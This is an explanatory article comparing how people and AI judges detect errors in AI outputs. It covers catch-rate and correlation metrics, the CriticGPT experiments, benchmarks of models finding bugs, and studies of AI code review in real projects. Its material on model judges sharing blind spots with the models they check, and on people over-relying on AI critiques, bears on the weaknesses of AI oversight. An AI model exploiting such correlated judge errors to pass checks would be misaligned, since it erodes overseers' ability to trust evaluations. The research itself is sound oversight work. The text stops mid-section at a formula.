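# Human and model error detection compared: what each catches and misses in AI outputs

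## What counts as detecting an error, and how it is measured

Error detection is the task of judging whether an AI model's output is wrong. The output may be a summary, a computer program, a mathematical proof, a description of a photograph, or the record of what an AI agent did while working through someone's email. The person or model that judges the output is the checker. The checker used to usually be a person, but increasingly it is a model judge, an AI model instructed to say whether an output is right or wrong, or to list its errors.

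Comparing people and models is useful because they may miss different errors. If they do, using both catches more than either could alone. Otherwise, the second checker adds work and a false sense of safety. Researchers can find out mostly by counting the errors each one misses, but the counts depend on what the checker had to do, who decided what was really wrong, and how the experimenters picked the outputs.

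### Whether, where and why

At a minimum, a checker judges whether an output contains an error. Locating the error, such as the first bad step of a proof, is harder, and explaining it well enough for someone else to confirm it is usually harder still.

A checker may reject a bad answer for the wrong reason, so its score for judging whether answers are flawed can be much higher than its score for identifying the flaws. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains long solutions to difficult questions in medicine, science, mathematics, programming and the constructed language Lojban, with expert notes on what is wrong in the flawed ones. Eight models were scored on their verdicts and on whether they named the same flaw as the experts. In one programming set, the checker judges whether an argument about a piece of code is sound. The best model scored 0.97 out of 1 on the verdict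 but named the right flaw in only 77% of the bad arguments. Human experts scored 0.89 on the verdict and named the right flaw in 60%. Among bad arguments that happened to reach the right conclusion, the best model named the flaw 40% of the time and the experts 26%. The scoring method may explain some of the shortfall, because experts often describe the same flaw differently, and a Claude model decided which descriptions matched.

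Earlier models were weak at locating errors. BIG-Bench Mistake, a 2024 test by Tyen and colleagues, requires a model to find the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning about puzzles such as sorting words or tracking shuffled objects. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, far outscored the older GPT-4 and came near the maximum on some of the five tasks. *MMErroR* (2026) tested whether models can name the type of error in reasoning that involves pictures. Human experts classified between 76% and 90% of the errors correctly, compared with 60% for the best open-weight model (one that anybody can download). Proprietary models did better than that but fell well short of the experts.

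### Catch rate and false alarms

To score a checker, experimenters need a reference label for each output, which is the verdict they treat as true. The label may come from an expert, an answer key, a run of the code, or several people together. The catch rate, or recall, is the share of real errors that the checker flags. A false alarm is a reported error where there is none. Neither the catch rate nor the number of false alarms means much alone, because a checker can catch every error by flagging everything or avoid false alarms by flagging nothing.

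Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. A person who reads them all catches 60 of the 100 and wrongly flags 45 correct outputs. A model judge catches 80 and wrongly flags 90.

| | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, of 100 | 60 | 80 |
| False alarms, on 900 correct outputs | 45 | 90 |
| Precision (share of flags that are right) | 57% | 47% |
| Accuracy (share of all verdicts that are right) | 91.5% | 89.0% |

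The model finds a third more errors, yet the person is more accurate. A checker that approved all 1,000 outputs without reading them would be 90.0% accurate, which is higher than the model's score. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure when errors are rare. Many papers report F1 instead, the harmonic mean of precision and catch rate, but it is 0.59 for both checkers and so doesn't show the difference between them. F1 also depends on the class it is computed for. Recchia and colleagues compute it for correct solutions, so their verdict scores reflect how well a checker recognises good work as much as how well it spots bad work.

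### Errors that both sides miss

Suppose a person and a model check the same outputs, which contain 100 errors. The person catches 60 and the model catches 80. If their misses are unrelated, the model misses a fifth of the 40 errors the person misses, so 8 get past both. If instead the model catches 58 of the 60 errors the person catches, the person adds only 2 to the model's 80, and 18 get past both. Each checker's catch rate is the same in both cases. The difference is error correlation, the extent to which two checkers go wrong on the same items.

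One measure of it compares the share of items on which both are wrong with the share that chance would give:

excess joint error = P(both wrong) − P(person wrong) × P(model wrong)

Dividing this by √[P(person wrong) × P(person right) × P(model wrong) × P(model right)] gives a correlation coefficient, phi, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated. Among the 100 wrong outputs, the case with 18 shared misses has an excess of 0.18 − 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.10 and a phi of about 0.51. Over all 1,000 outputs, phi is about 0.16, assuming that five false alarms coincide, which is roughly the number expected by chance. Phi is lower here because the false alarms outnumber the misses and barely overlap. A correlation computed on wrong outputs alone therefore should not be compared directly with one computed on all outputs.

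Models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. This measure doesn't work for right-or-wrong verdicts, because two mistaken checkers always give the same verdict. Still, a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is testing will mark the mistake as correct. Judges in the study overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from their own provider.

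Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation between judges' verdicts directly. Each judge had to pick the better of two responses. Ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two styles of prompt each, had a mean error correlation of 0.21. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × mean correlation)

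Ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Three much stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, which makes them equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. They erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. One possible explanation is that some items are hard for every judge. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, measured by the weaker judges' failures, the correlation among frontier models hardly changed. This is evidence against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, since the items that are hard for a small model may not be the ones that are hard for a large model. A less correlated group of judges is also not necessarily more accurate. A majority vote of the three strong judges was right 93.3% of the time, compared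 with 91.5% for a larger and less correlated mixture of strong and weak judges.

People may be one source of less correlated verdicts. The multi-task study *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found a phi correlation of 0.41 between human panels and models, compared with 0.60 between two models.

### Opportunity, risk and the perfect chooser

To work out what a combination could gain, Shi and colleagues split the disagreements into two shares:

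opportunity = P(human right, model wrong)

risk = P(human wrong, model right)

Being right means either flagging a bad output or approving a good one. In the example with unrelated misses, the person is right and the model wrong on 97 outputs, made up of 12 errors that only the person caught and 85 false alarms that only the model raised, so opportunity is 9.7%. The model is right and the person wrong on 72 outputs, made up of 32 errors that only the model caught and 40 false alarms that only the person raised, so risk is 7.2%.

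The perfect chooser is an imagined rule that takes the correct verdict whenever either side has it. Its accuracy is the model's accuracy plus the opportunity, or 98.7%. Its gain over the better of the two sides is always

gain = min(opportunity, risk)

Human accuracy is the share of items on which both are right plus the opportunity, and model accuracy is the same share plus the risk. The perfect chooser's accuracy is the sum of all three, so its gain over the better side is the smaller of the opportunity and the risk, here 98.7 − 91.5 = 7.2 points. With 18 shared misses instead of 8, the opportunity falls to 8.7%, the risk to 6.2%, and the gain to 6.2 points. If the opportunity is large and the risk is tiny, the person is better and could do the job alone, so there is little reason to combine the two.

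A real system does not have the reference labels, so it cannot choose perfectly between the two checkers' verdicts. It could act on every flag from either checker. In the example with unrelated misses, this catches 92 errors but raises 130 false alarms, and accuracy is 86.2%, lower than either checker's own. This approach is worthwhile only when missing an error does far more harm than an unnecessary second look.

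Routing is more selective because it decides item by item whether the human or the model verdict counts. If the model's verdict is the default, routing items to the person helps only if those items contain more opportunity than risk. Most routing rules use confidence, a numerical estimate of how likely a verdict is to be right, which the checker reports or somebody computes from its repeated answers. Confidence is well calibrated if verdicts with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. It discriminates well if it is higher on right verdicts than on wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly drawn right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, and 0.5 is chance level. A checker that is right on 80% of items and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence can't help decide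 which items to route.

People and models can also work on the same verdict. Assistance means showing a human checker material from a model before they decide. The danger is over-reliance, which means doing worse when shown a wrong suggestion than one would have done alone. An average can hide this, so Shi and colleagues score people separately on the items the model got right and the items it got wrong. If assistance raises the first score and lowers the second, people are following the model. The opportunity then shrinks even if overall human accuracy stays the same.

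### What makes a comparison unfair

Studies measure "human performance" with people of very different expertise. Crowd workers often stand in for experts, but outscoring them doesn't show that a model would outscore a security engineer or a surgeon. Experts also differ from one another. The low and high expert baselines in *MMErroR* are 76% and 90%. For one of their medical sets, Recchia and colleagues used a single clinician as the baseline but built the reference labels from several clinicians' views, and they acknowledge that a panel might have scored higher.

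Panel size also affects measured accuracy. A panel's answer is the most common answer among several people who judged the same item separately. If each person is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority answer is right 78% of the time with three people and 87% with seven. In Shi and colleagues' study, leftover data from an earlier collection accidentally gave the unassisted panels 7.26 answers per question on one factual dataset, against about 3.15 for the assisted panels. The larger panels made unassisted people look more accurate and reversed the apparent effect of assistance until the researchers removed the old data.

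Often only one side of a comparison has the right tools. A model that can search the web has an advantage in checking facts over a person who can't, and being able to run a program gives a similar advantage in finding bugs. The models had search on two of Shi and colleagues' factual datasets. The instructions to human raters mostly did not say whether they could look things up, and nobody knows how many did.

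Whether people or models do better can also depend on the time allowed and how the task is presented. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put the same 960 questions about images to people and 20 models. Thirteen models beat people who saw each image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, but only six beat people who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked.

The errors may be planted or natural. Planted errors come with a reference label, because whoever inserted them knows where they are. But they may not resemble the errors models make on their own, and a checker may learn the style of the person who planted them. Natural errors avoid these problems, but someone has to find them first, and any error that nobody finds is recorded as correct.

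The choice of items can bias a result in either direction. Researchers often choose items that models fail on, because they learn little from easy ones. Shi and colleagues included only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, and rejected several on which it was nearly perfect. That is sensible for studying combinations, but the resulting opportunity is a poor guide to how often a person would correct a model in ordinary use. In the example of 1,000 outputs with 8 shared misses, the model misjudged 110. If a study took the extreme step of keeping only those 110, the person would be right on 97 of them, or 88%, and the model on none, although the two were nearly equally accurate on the full set.

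Using human verdicts as reference labels is perhaps the most awkward problem, because it hides the errors that people miss. Suppose 20 of the model's 90 false alarms were real errors that both the labellers and the person in the experiment had missed. With corrected labels, the model's catch rate would rise from 80% to 83%, and the person's would fall from 60% to 50%. Mistakes in reference labels are common enough to matter. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) manually reviewed tests that models had nearly mastered and found that, on most of them, the majority of apparent model errors came from wrong labels or bad questions.

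Readers often cannot tell which of these problems apply. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 reports that introduced tests of image understanding and found no human baseline in 52 of them. Only one stated a time limit for its human participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, asks for the number of people in a human baseline, their qualifications, the resources available to them and how the researchers recruited them.

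### Two early experiments

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models at OpenAI to write critiques of summaries. Labellers received a long passage, a question about it and a summary answering the question, and listed as many flaws in the summary as they could. In the assisted condition, they also saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Assisted labellers reported about 50% more flaws.

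That increase might have come from people accepting invalid critiques. To test this, the researchers had some labellers write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw and later judge the critiques of those summaries. Unassisted checkers found the planted flaw 27% of the time, and assisted checkers found it 45% of the time. With assistance, valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, while the share of critiques that were valid barely changed, from 73% to 71%. Across the whole experiment, most of the additional flaws found with assistance were minor, and many were omissions.

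Labellers found the model's critiques helpful less often than human ones. The model was also better at judging whether a summary had a flaw than at writing a critique that exposed the flaw, and Saunders and colleagues saw no clear sign that larger models closed this gap. In 2024, OpenAI applied the approach to program code with a model called CriticGPT.

Whether models could do the checking alone was the question for Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*. Their benchmark, ReaLMistake, contains 900 responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, with natural errors rather than planted ones. The models had to write maths problems that met a list of requirements, check every part of a claim against evidence, or recognise questions that a false detail made unanswerable. Fourteen academics and graduate students labelled the responses, and a second annotator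 verified each label. Twelve models then had to say whether each response contained an error. The catch rates on GPT-4's responses for two of the strongest were far below those of human experts:

| Task behind the response | Experts | GPT-4 (January 2024 version) | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing maths problems | 82% | 60% | 36% |
| Checking claims against evidence | 96% | 12% | 39% |
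| Recognising unanswerable questions | 86% | 13% | 26% |

GPT-4 missed most errors, but when it flagged a response it was right about nine times in ten. Across the twelve models, the stronger ones had higher precision but caught a smaller share of errors. Neither asking a model five times and taking the majority answer nor taking a vote among several models improved the results.

The design favoured people because Kamoi and colleagues built the tasks so that models would make mistakes, kept the material within high-school mathematics and Wikipedia, and used expert verdicts as the reference labels. The expert scores also rest on only 35 responses per task, about 22 of them wrong, so one more miss would lower a catch rate by more than four points. These limitations are far too small to explain a gap between 12% and 96%.

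Newer models closed the gap, at least on other material. Recchia and colleagues tested models from 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and the best model matched or beat the human baseline on most of the datasets that had one. On the medical questions, the best model scored 0.94 on the verdict, against 0.55 for the clinician, and named the right flaw in 80% of the bad solutions, against 34%. The comparison somewhat favors the models because it uses the best of eight for each task. On explanations of surgery, the best model and the baseline, a vote of three clinicians, both scored 0.94. In Lojban, a language with very few speakers, a single human expert outscored every model except o3.

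## Planted and natural bugs in model-written code

The summaries in OpenAI's 2022 experiment were easy to check. Leike, Wu and Yeh, who worked on it, wrote that people need only about ten minutes to evaluate such a summary, and that harder tasks would reveal more about the limits of AI assistance. OpenAI later tested this assistance on code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that critiques programs, and compared it with ChatGPT and with paid contractors. They present the work as the first demonstration that such help lets people assess model-written answers to real tasks more thoroughly.

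In *Decoding Logic Errors*, an earlier test with toy examples, Macneil, Tran and colleagues (2023) gave 964 students in a first-year programming course three short C functions, each either correct or containing one planted error. GPT-3 and GPT-4 both beat the students. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on the faulty functions but did badly on the correct ones, because it kept reporting trivial matters such as naming conventions. The scoring widened this gap, because a response to faulty code counted as right if it named the planted error, however many imaginary errors it also listed.

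### How contractors planted the bugs

OpenAI had a practical reason to study code review. It trains ChatGPT on contractors' ratings of the model's answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, so training can reward bugs that the contractors miss.

The code in the experiment came from that rating pipeline. McAleese and colleagues selected answers in which at least half the lines were Python and kept the largest block of code. A contractor then added a subtle bug to the code and wrote an explanation of it, as if they had caught it in a review. In one example, the original function builds n separate empty lists. The altered version looks equivalent but creates n references to a single list, so changing one changes them all.

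The contractors could run a critic model on the altered code and were instructed to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce this requirement, but found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler. It also put the models at a disadvantage in the later comparison, because the contractors screened the bugs against a model but not against a second person.

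### Training the critic and scoring the critiques

The contractor who planted a bug then ranked four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one made from the contractor's own explanation. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, which predicts how highly a person would rate a critique. They then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

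Planted bugs helped because they gave contractors something definite to look for. Contractors agreed more often on whether a critique identified the planted bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated evaluations.

In the evaluation, contractors compared four critiques of the same code without knowing which were human. They rated each from 1 to 7 on several questions:

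- whether it named the known bug
- whether it missed any clear and severe problem
- whether it contained a nitpick, meaning a small and unhelpful complaint
- whether it reported a problem that did not exist
- how concise it was
- how good it was overall, relative to the others

The human critiques came from the same pool of contractors, who reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and look things up, and they spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. No contractor rated their own work.

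### What each side caught and invented

Both models caught many more planted bugs than the contractors did, and CriticGPT caught the most. McAleese and colleagues published these catch rates as a bar chart, without exact figures. Raters preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time.

The second test set contained natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made and a contractor had pointed out during ordinary rating. The models' lead was smaller here. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons, and to ChatGPT's in 62.7%. The published margins of error are two or three points at a 69% confidence level. At the usual 95% level they would be about twice as wide, and both results would still be above 50%.

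The 63% measures preference between whole critiques rather than the share of bugs caught, so a critique could win by being clearer or more concise. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) attributes part of the lead over ChatGPT to fewer nitpicks and invented problems. The natural set also gave people an advantage, since a person had already caught every bug in it.

Contractors working alone wrote far fewer critiques with an invented bug or a nitpick than CriticGPT or ChatGPT did. CriticGPT's rate was substantially lower than ChatGPT's, but McAleese and colleagues describe it as still quite high. They published these rates only as bars too. In one of their examples, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only inside a directory called "/safedir". Its code tested whether the file's path begins with those characters. CriticGPT correctly flagged that a directory with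 a similar name would pass the test. It also criticized the function for opening files only for reading, although the task required nothing else.

### Catching more and inventing more

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. With reinforcement learning alone, CriticGPT's claims were more often right, but its critiques of code with natural bugs could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's.

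McAleese and colleagues therefore added a search step called Force Sampling Beam Search. A critique consists of passages quoted from the code, each followed by a comment. The search forces the model to quote further passages and comment on them, which produces critiques of different lengths, 28 samples in all for each program. It then picks the critique with the highest value of

score = reward-model score + length modifier × number of quoted passages

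Suppose a critique with two quoted passages has a reward-model score of 2.0, and one with five passages has 1.4. With a length modifier of 0.1 per passage, the short critique wins by 2.2 to 1.9. With a modifier of 0.3, the long one wins by 2.9 to 2.6. Raising the modifier makes the critic catch more bugs and invent more, without retraining. The standard setting gave four quoted passages on average. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT, because finding out would have meant repeating the whole training process at each setting.

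### A person and the critic together

To test assisted reviewing, the researchers pre-filled each contractor's form with CriticGPT's critique. Contractors could keep, edit or delete each comment and add their own. They often kept or deleted comments, but added new ones less often.

On natural bugs, raters preferred assisted contractors' critiques to those of unassisted contractors in 60.4% of comparisons. Assisted contractors were more comprehensive than unassisted ones. They invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT alone but did not catch more real ones. For a given level of comprehensiveness, their critiques contained fewer spurious claims than the search could achieve by changing the length modifier.

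The contractors mainly filtered the model's claims. They may have had little to add because the model had already found most of what they would have found, or the completed form may have discouraged them from looking further. This experiment can't separate these explanations, but one in which people reviewed the code before seeing the critique could. There was some over-reliance, as OpenAI acknowledges that its contractors sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing nonexistent problems in the model's critiques.

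In a side experiment on harder code, critiques from an early version of the critic also failed to make a significant difference. Contractors saw two solutions to a competitive programming problem and had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed the problem's tests, without running either. The critic had only one attempt at each critique, although ChatGPT needed many attempts to produce a correct solution to problems this hard.

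### Limits of the comparison

McAleese and colleagues write that it is "surely possible to find some people" who could outperform the models. They give three reasons for the contractors' poor results, in order of importance: the contractors wrote shorter reviews, they sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge (of a particular Python library, for instance), and some of the bugs were hard. The shorter reviews were partly a matter of thoroughness, and people with a stronger incentive to keep looking might have done better. The experiment therefore shows that the models beat the workforce OpenAI actually used, which matters for training ChatGPT, but it provides little evidence about expert programmers.

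The programs were also short, and none spanned several files, so the critic did not have to navigate a large project. When OpenAI later built a code reviewer for practical use, it called CriticGPT unsuitable for deployment.

The planted bugs were more severe than the natural ones and harder for people to find. Before the search step, CriticGPT had learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs, so its catch rate on planted bugs overstates how well it would catch other bugs. The natural set leaves out any bugs the first contractor missed.

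One experiment did look for errors that people had missed. McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases judged that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the rating was similarly poor only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only answers the critic flagged, and a critique can persuade people of a problem that isn't there. But the fourfold difference makes it likely that the first contractors missed real errors.

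### Later tests with known bugs

Newer models have been tested on finding bugs in whole software projects. The main tests of 2026 use natural bugs that developers confirmed by fixing them. The human result comes from the project's history rather than from a new human review of the code. People, not models, also wrote much of that code.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 changes to public projects, each of which introduced a known bug. In half of them, a human reviewer caught the bug before the project accepted the change, and in the other half, developers fixed it only afterwards. An AI agent received each change and the surrounding project, without being told that there was a bug, and wrote a ranked list of comments. Three model judges then decided by majority whether any of the first five comments identified the known bug.

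| Checker | Bugs reviewers caught | Bugs reviewers missed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |

The human score of 50% results from the test's design, so the last column does not show that Claude Opus 5 is a better reviewer than a person. The middle columns show that the model found nearly two-thirds of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, but missed a fifth of those they had caught. Together, the model and the human reviewers caught 82.1% of the bugs. Their misses correlate only weakly, with a phi of about 0.17 across these buggy changes. The test does not count false alarms, so it can't show how many useless comments a developer would have to read to get this benefit.

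Yang and colleagues also found that people did relatively better than agents on maintainability problems and relatively worse on severe bugs and reliability problems. Some of this difference could come from how they collected the bugs. If reviewers miss a severe bug, it will probably cause a failure that somebody reports, and then be counted as a human miss. Code that is hard to maintain seldom leads to such a report, so it enters the data mainly when a reviewer catches it.

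The models did worse on 800 similar tasks from two large private repositories, with catch rates up to 25.5% lower. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the public projects. Finding the rest required knowing the wider project or running the program, and CriticGPT's short snippets had tested neither.

*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) had agents search whole projects rather than examine a particular change. The agents searched 20 projects, as they stood at the start of 2025, for 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. The best run, by GPT-5.6 Sol, found 20.8% of these bugs, and only 6.7% of its reports matched a fix. But a panel of models, instructed to demonstrate each bug on a real input, confirmed 84% of the unmatched reports it examined across nine models. The researchers graded 180 reports without seeing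 the panel's verdicts and agreed with it on 93% of those that both sides could settle.

The human catch rate in this test is 100% by construction, so the low model scores don't show that people are better at finding bugs. The maintainers may never have noticed the bugs the agents reported, or may have thought they weren't worth fixing. The scores do show how little the agents' reports overlap with the maintainers' fixes. Within a given type of bug, repeated runs of the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna typically overlapped with one another about six times as much as with the maintainers' fixes, so a second run of the same model is a poor substitute for a human reviewer.

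Greater effort also had a different effect than in the CriticGPT experiment. When GPT-5.6 Luna had more computation for reasoning, its reports rose from 2,027 to 6,636 and its catch rate from 5.3% to 17.3%, while the share of reports matching a fix stayed near 7%. That share would have fallen if the extra reports had been weaker guesses.

Better detection by a model does not necessarily help the person using it. Yang and colleagues describe a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code while they could see a model's review. The model's comments redirected the developers' attention. They found more of the minor issues but no more of the serious ones, and they saved no time.

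## Reviews of code changes in working repositories

A reviewer in a working project has more to decide than a checker in a test with known bugs, where the target is clear. Developers propose a change as a pull request, a set of edits that others can read and comment on before a maintainer merges or rejects it. The reviewer may ask whether the project needs the change, whether anything is missing, whether it relies on a practice the project has dropped, and whether it fits how the rest of the code works. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) summarises older studies of human review, in which about 75% of comments concerned maintainability, such as readability, naming and structure, rather than malfunctions.

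Most of the evidence on this wider task comes from records of real projects. These records contain no reference labels, so researchers rely on substitutes, such as whether an agent raises the same concern as a person or whether the author acts on a comment.

### Files that instruct coding agents

Yang, He and Zhou studied files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, which tell a coding agent which commands to run in a project, which conventions to follow and which files to leave alone. These files are ordinary prose, so no compiler or test can reject a bad edit, yet one wrong line can affect everything the agent does in the project. The study covers 2,870 pull requests that changed such files in 2,246 public projects. Only 27.6% of the pull requests received a comment that evaluated the change to the instructions. The share among all such changes is probably lower, because the researchers included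 only pull requests with a comment from someone other than the author.

The researchers sorted the comments into 16 kinds of concern without knowing whether a person or an AI reviewer had written them. Eight of the kinds show the contrast:

| Concern | Share of human comments | Share of AI comments |
|---|---|---|
| Something is missing (completeness) | 24.6% | 5.4% |
| A stated fact is wrong | 7.8% | 2.5% |
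| The content has no practical value | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| The rule or file should not exist | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| The content is out of date | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| A command, path or link does not work | 5.1% | 8.2% |
| The text conflicts with another rule or file | 4.5% | 11.6% |
| Spelling, formatting or layout | 2.8% | 19.0% |

One human reviewer asked, "are we certain we want AIs to be using onlyIf?" Another pointed out that the instructions mentioned a directory that had never existed in the project. AI reviewers mostly commented on things they could check against the text or the repository, and another 39.5% of their comments only summarised the change. Of the human comments, 18.9% were approvals with no reasons given.

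These shares show what each group comments on, not how much it catches. To test what agents could catch, the researchers gave three of them 446 of the pull requests, along with the full repository as it stood at the time of review. The researchers had already checked the validity of the 1,912 concerns that people raised about these changes. Two human judges counted a concern as recovered only if an agent's review raised it and took the same position on it. OpenCode, running DeepSeek V4 Pro, recovered 3.9% of the concerns, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 3.2%, and Codex with GPT-5.5 1.3%. Together they recovered 6.9%.

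Most of the missed concerns were worth raising. Where the outcome is known, authors acted on 71% of the concerns that all three agents missed, compared with 55% of those that at least one agent caught. Both figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers counted an author's action as one sign that a concern was valid.

The agents got no credit for valid concerns that the human reviewers had missed, so the low figures show little overlap with the human reviews but do not show that the agents' reviews were worthless. The agents also ran their products' ordinary code-review commands, and most pull requests in the wider collection changed files other than the instructions. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from agents looking for bugs in the code. Nearly a third of Codex's reviews were dismissals about a sentence long that did not discuss the instructions.

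At least one apparent mistake by the models is also open to question. Codex and Claude Code both objected to a file that called Java 21 the latest long-term support release, and said that Java 25 was. Yang, He and Zhou treat the claim about Java 25 as made up, but Java 25 did become a long-term support release in September 2025, so the models may have been applying later information to an older change.

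On ordinary code, agents find far more of the problems that people notice. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) turned human review comments into automated tests. A separate coding agent revised each change to follow the review being tested, and the review succeeded if the revised code passed the tests. Single review tools succeeded on 20–32% of the tasks, and four tools together on about 40%. A review can find the same problem as a person and still fail because it proposes a different fix. In one case, a person and Claude Code both noticed that a database field might be too short. Claude Code proposed a longer limit, while the person proposed a field with no limit, and the test accepted only the person's solution.

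The two studies score reviews differently, so the exact size of the gap between 20–32% and 1–4% means little, but the gap is large enough to suggest that instruction files are unusually hard for agents to review. Yang, He and Zhou attribute this to the lack of an outside standard for judging whether a rule is necessary or complete. A reviewer has to know what the project's developers want, and much of that may not be written down.

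### Which suggestions authors adopt

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source GitHub projects between 2022 and November 2025. Reviewers on GitHub can attach replacement code to a comment. The researchers counted such a suggestion as adopted if the merged code was closer to it than to the original code. By this measure, developers adopted 56.5% of suggestions from humans and 16.6% of those from AI agents.

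The agents made many more suggestions than people did, 88,011 against 25,673, so the numbers adopted were almost equal, at about 14,600 and 14,500. Among suggestions that addressed defects, about 5,500 of the adopted ones came from agents and about 330 from people. People often describe a problem without writing the replacement code, so these counts don't measure how many defects each group found. But an agent with a low adoption rate can still supply a large share of the fixes. Developers also had to read, or learn to ignore, the agents' other 73,400 suggestions.

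An agent's suggestion can identify a real problem even if the developer doesn't adopt it. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 unadopted agent suggestions that had received a reply. Of these, 28.7% were incorrect or would have broken the code, and 16.4% were unnecessary. In another 24.0%, the developer fixed the problem in a different way, which suggests that the agent had noticed something real. The sample may not be typical, because about 85% of the conversations that agents started got no reply.

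More than 95% of the agents' comments reported a defect or proposed an improvement. When people reviewed human-written code, 31% of their comments were attempts to understand the change, such as a question about why it removed a component used in testing. An adoption rate doesn't measure the value of such questions, which may lead an author to discover that the change is based on a wrong assumption.

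### Who reviews AI-written changes

Most of the code in that study came from people. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in public projects. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from agents, and 16% had some human participation. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found no review comments on 90.6% of pull requests.

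Duma and colleagues compared human and AI authors within the same projects and found that people took part in reviewing 30.1% of AI-written changes and 30.8% of human-written ones. Both totals include changes that received no review. The low overall rate of human review therefore probably has more to do with the projects in which agents work than with who wrote the code.

About 26% of human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. A count of human comments can therefore overstate how much people evaluated the code. It can also understate their evaluation, because the data don't capture maintainers who read a change carefully and approve it without comment.

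He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, used company records to follow 802 developers at a software company whose technical chief had told them in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. They nearly reached the target in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Each reviewer's load roughly doubled, automated review came to cover more changes than human review did, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without comment.

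The rates at which developers reversed or repaired merged changes stayed flat. This is some evidence that reduced human review did little immediate damage, though automated review was expanding at the same time and may have compensated. These rates also reflect only the problems that somebody noticed. The period of heaviest AI use lasted only a few months, and unnecessary or badly organised code could take longer to cause trouble.

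### OpenAI's deployed reviewer

OpenAI built a code reviewer for developers to use every day, so it had different priorities from CriticGPT. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer's training as part of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The reviewer checks every pull request inside OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also checking more than 100,000 external pull requests a day.

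Their main design choice was to accept a lower catch rate in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. A comment is worth making if its expected value is positive:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

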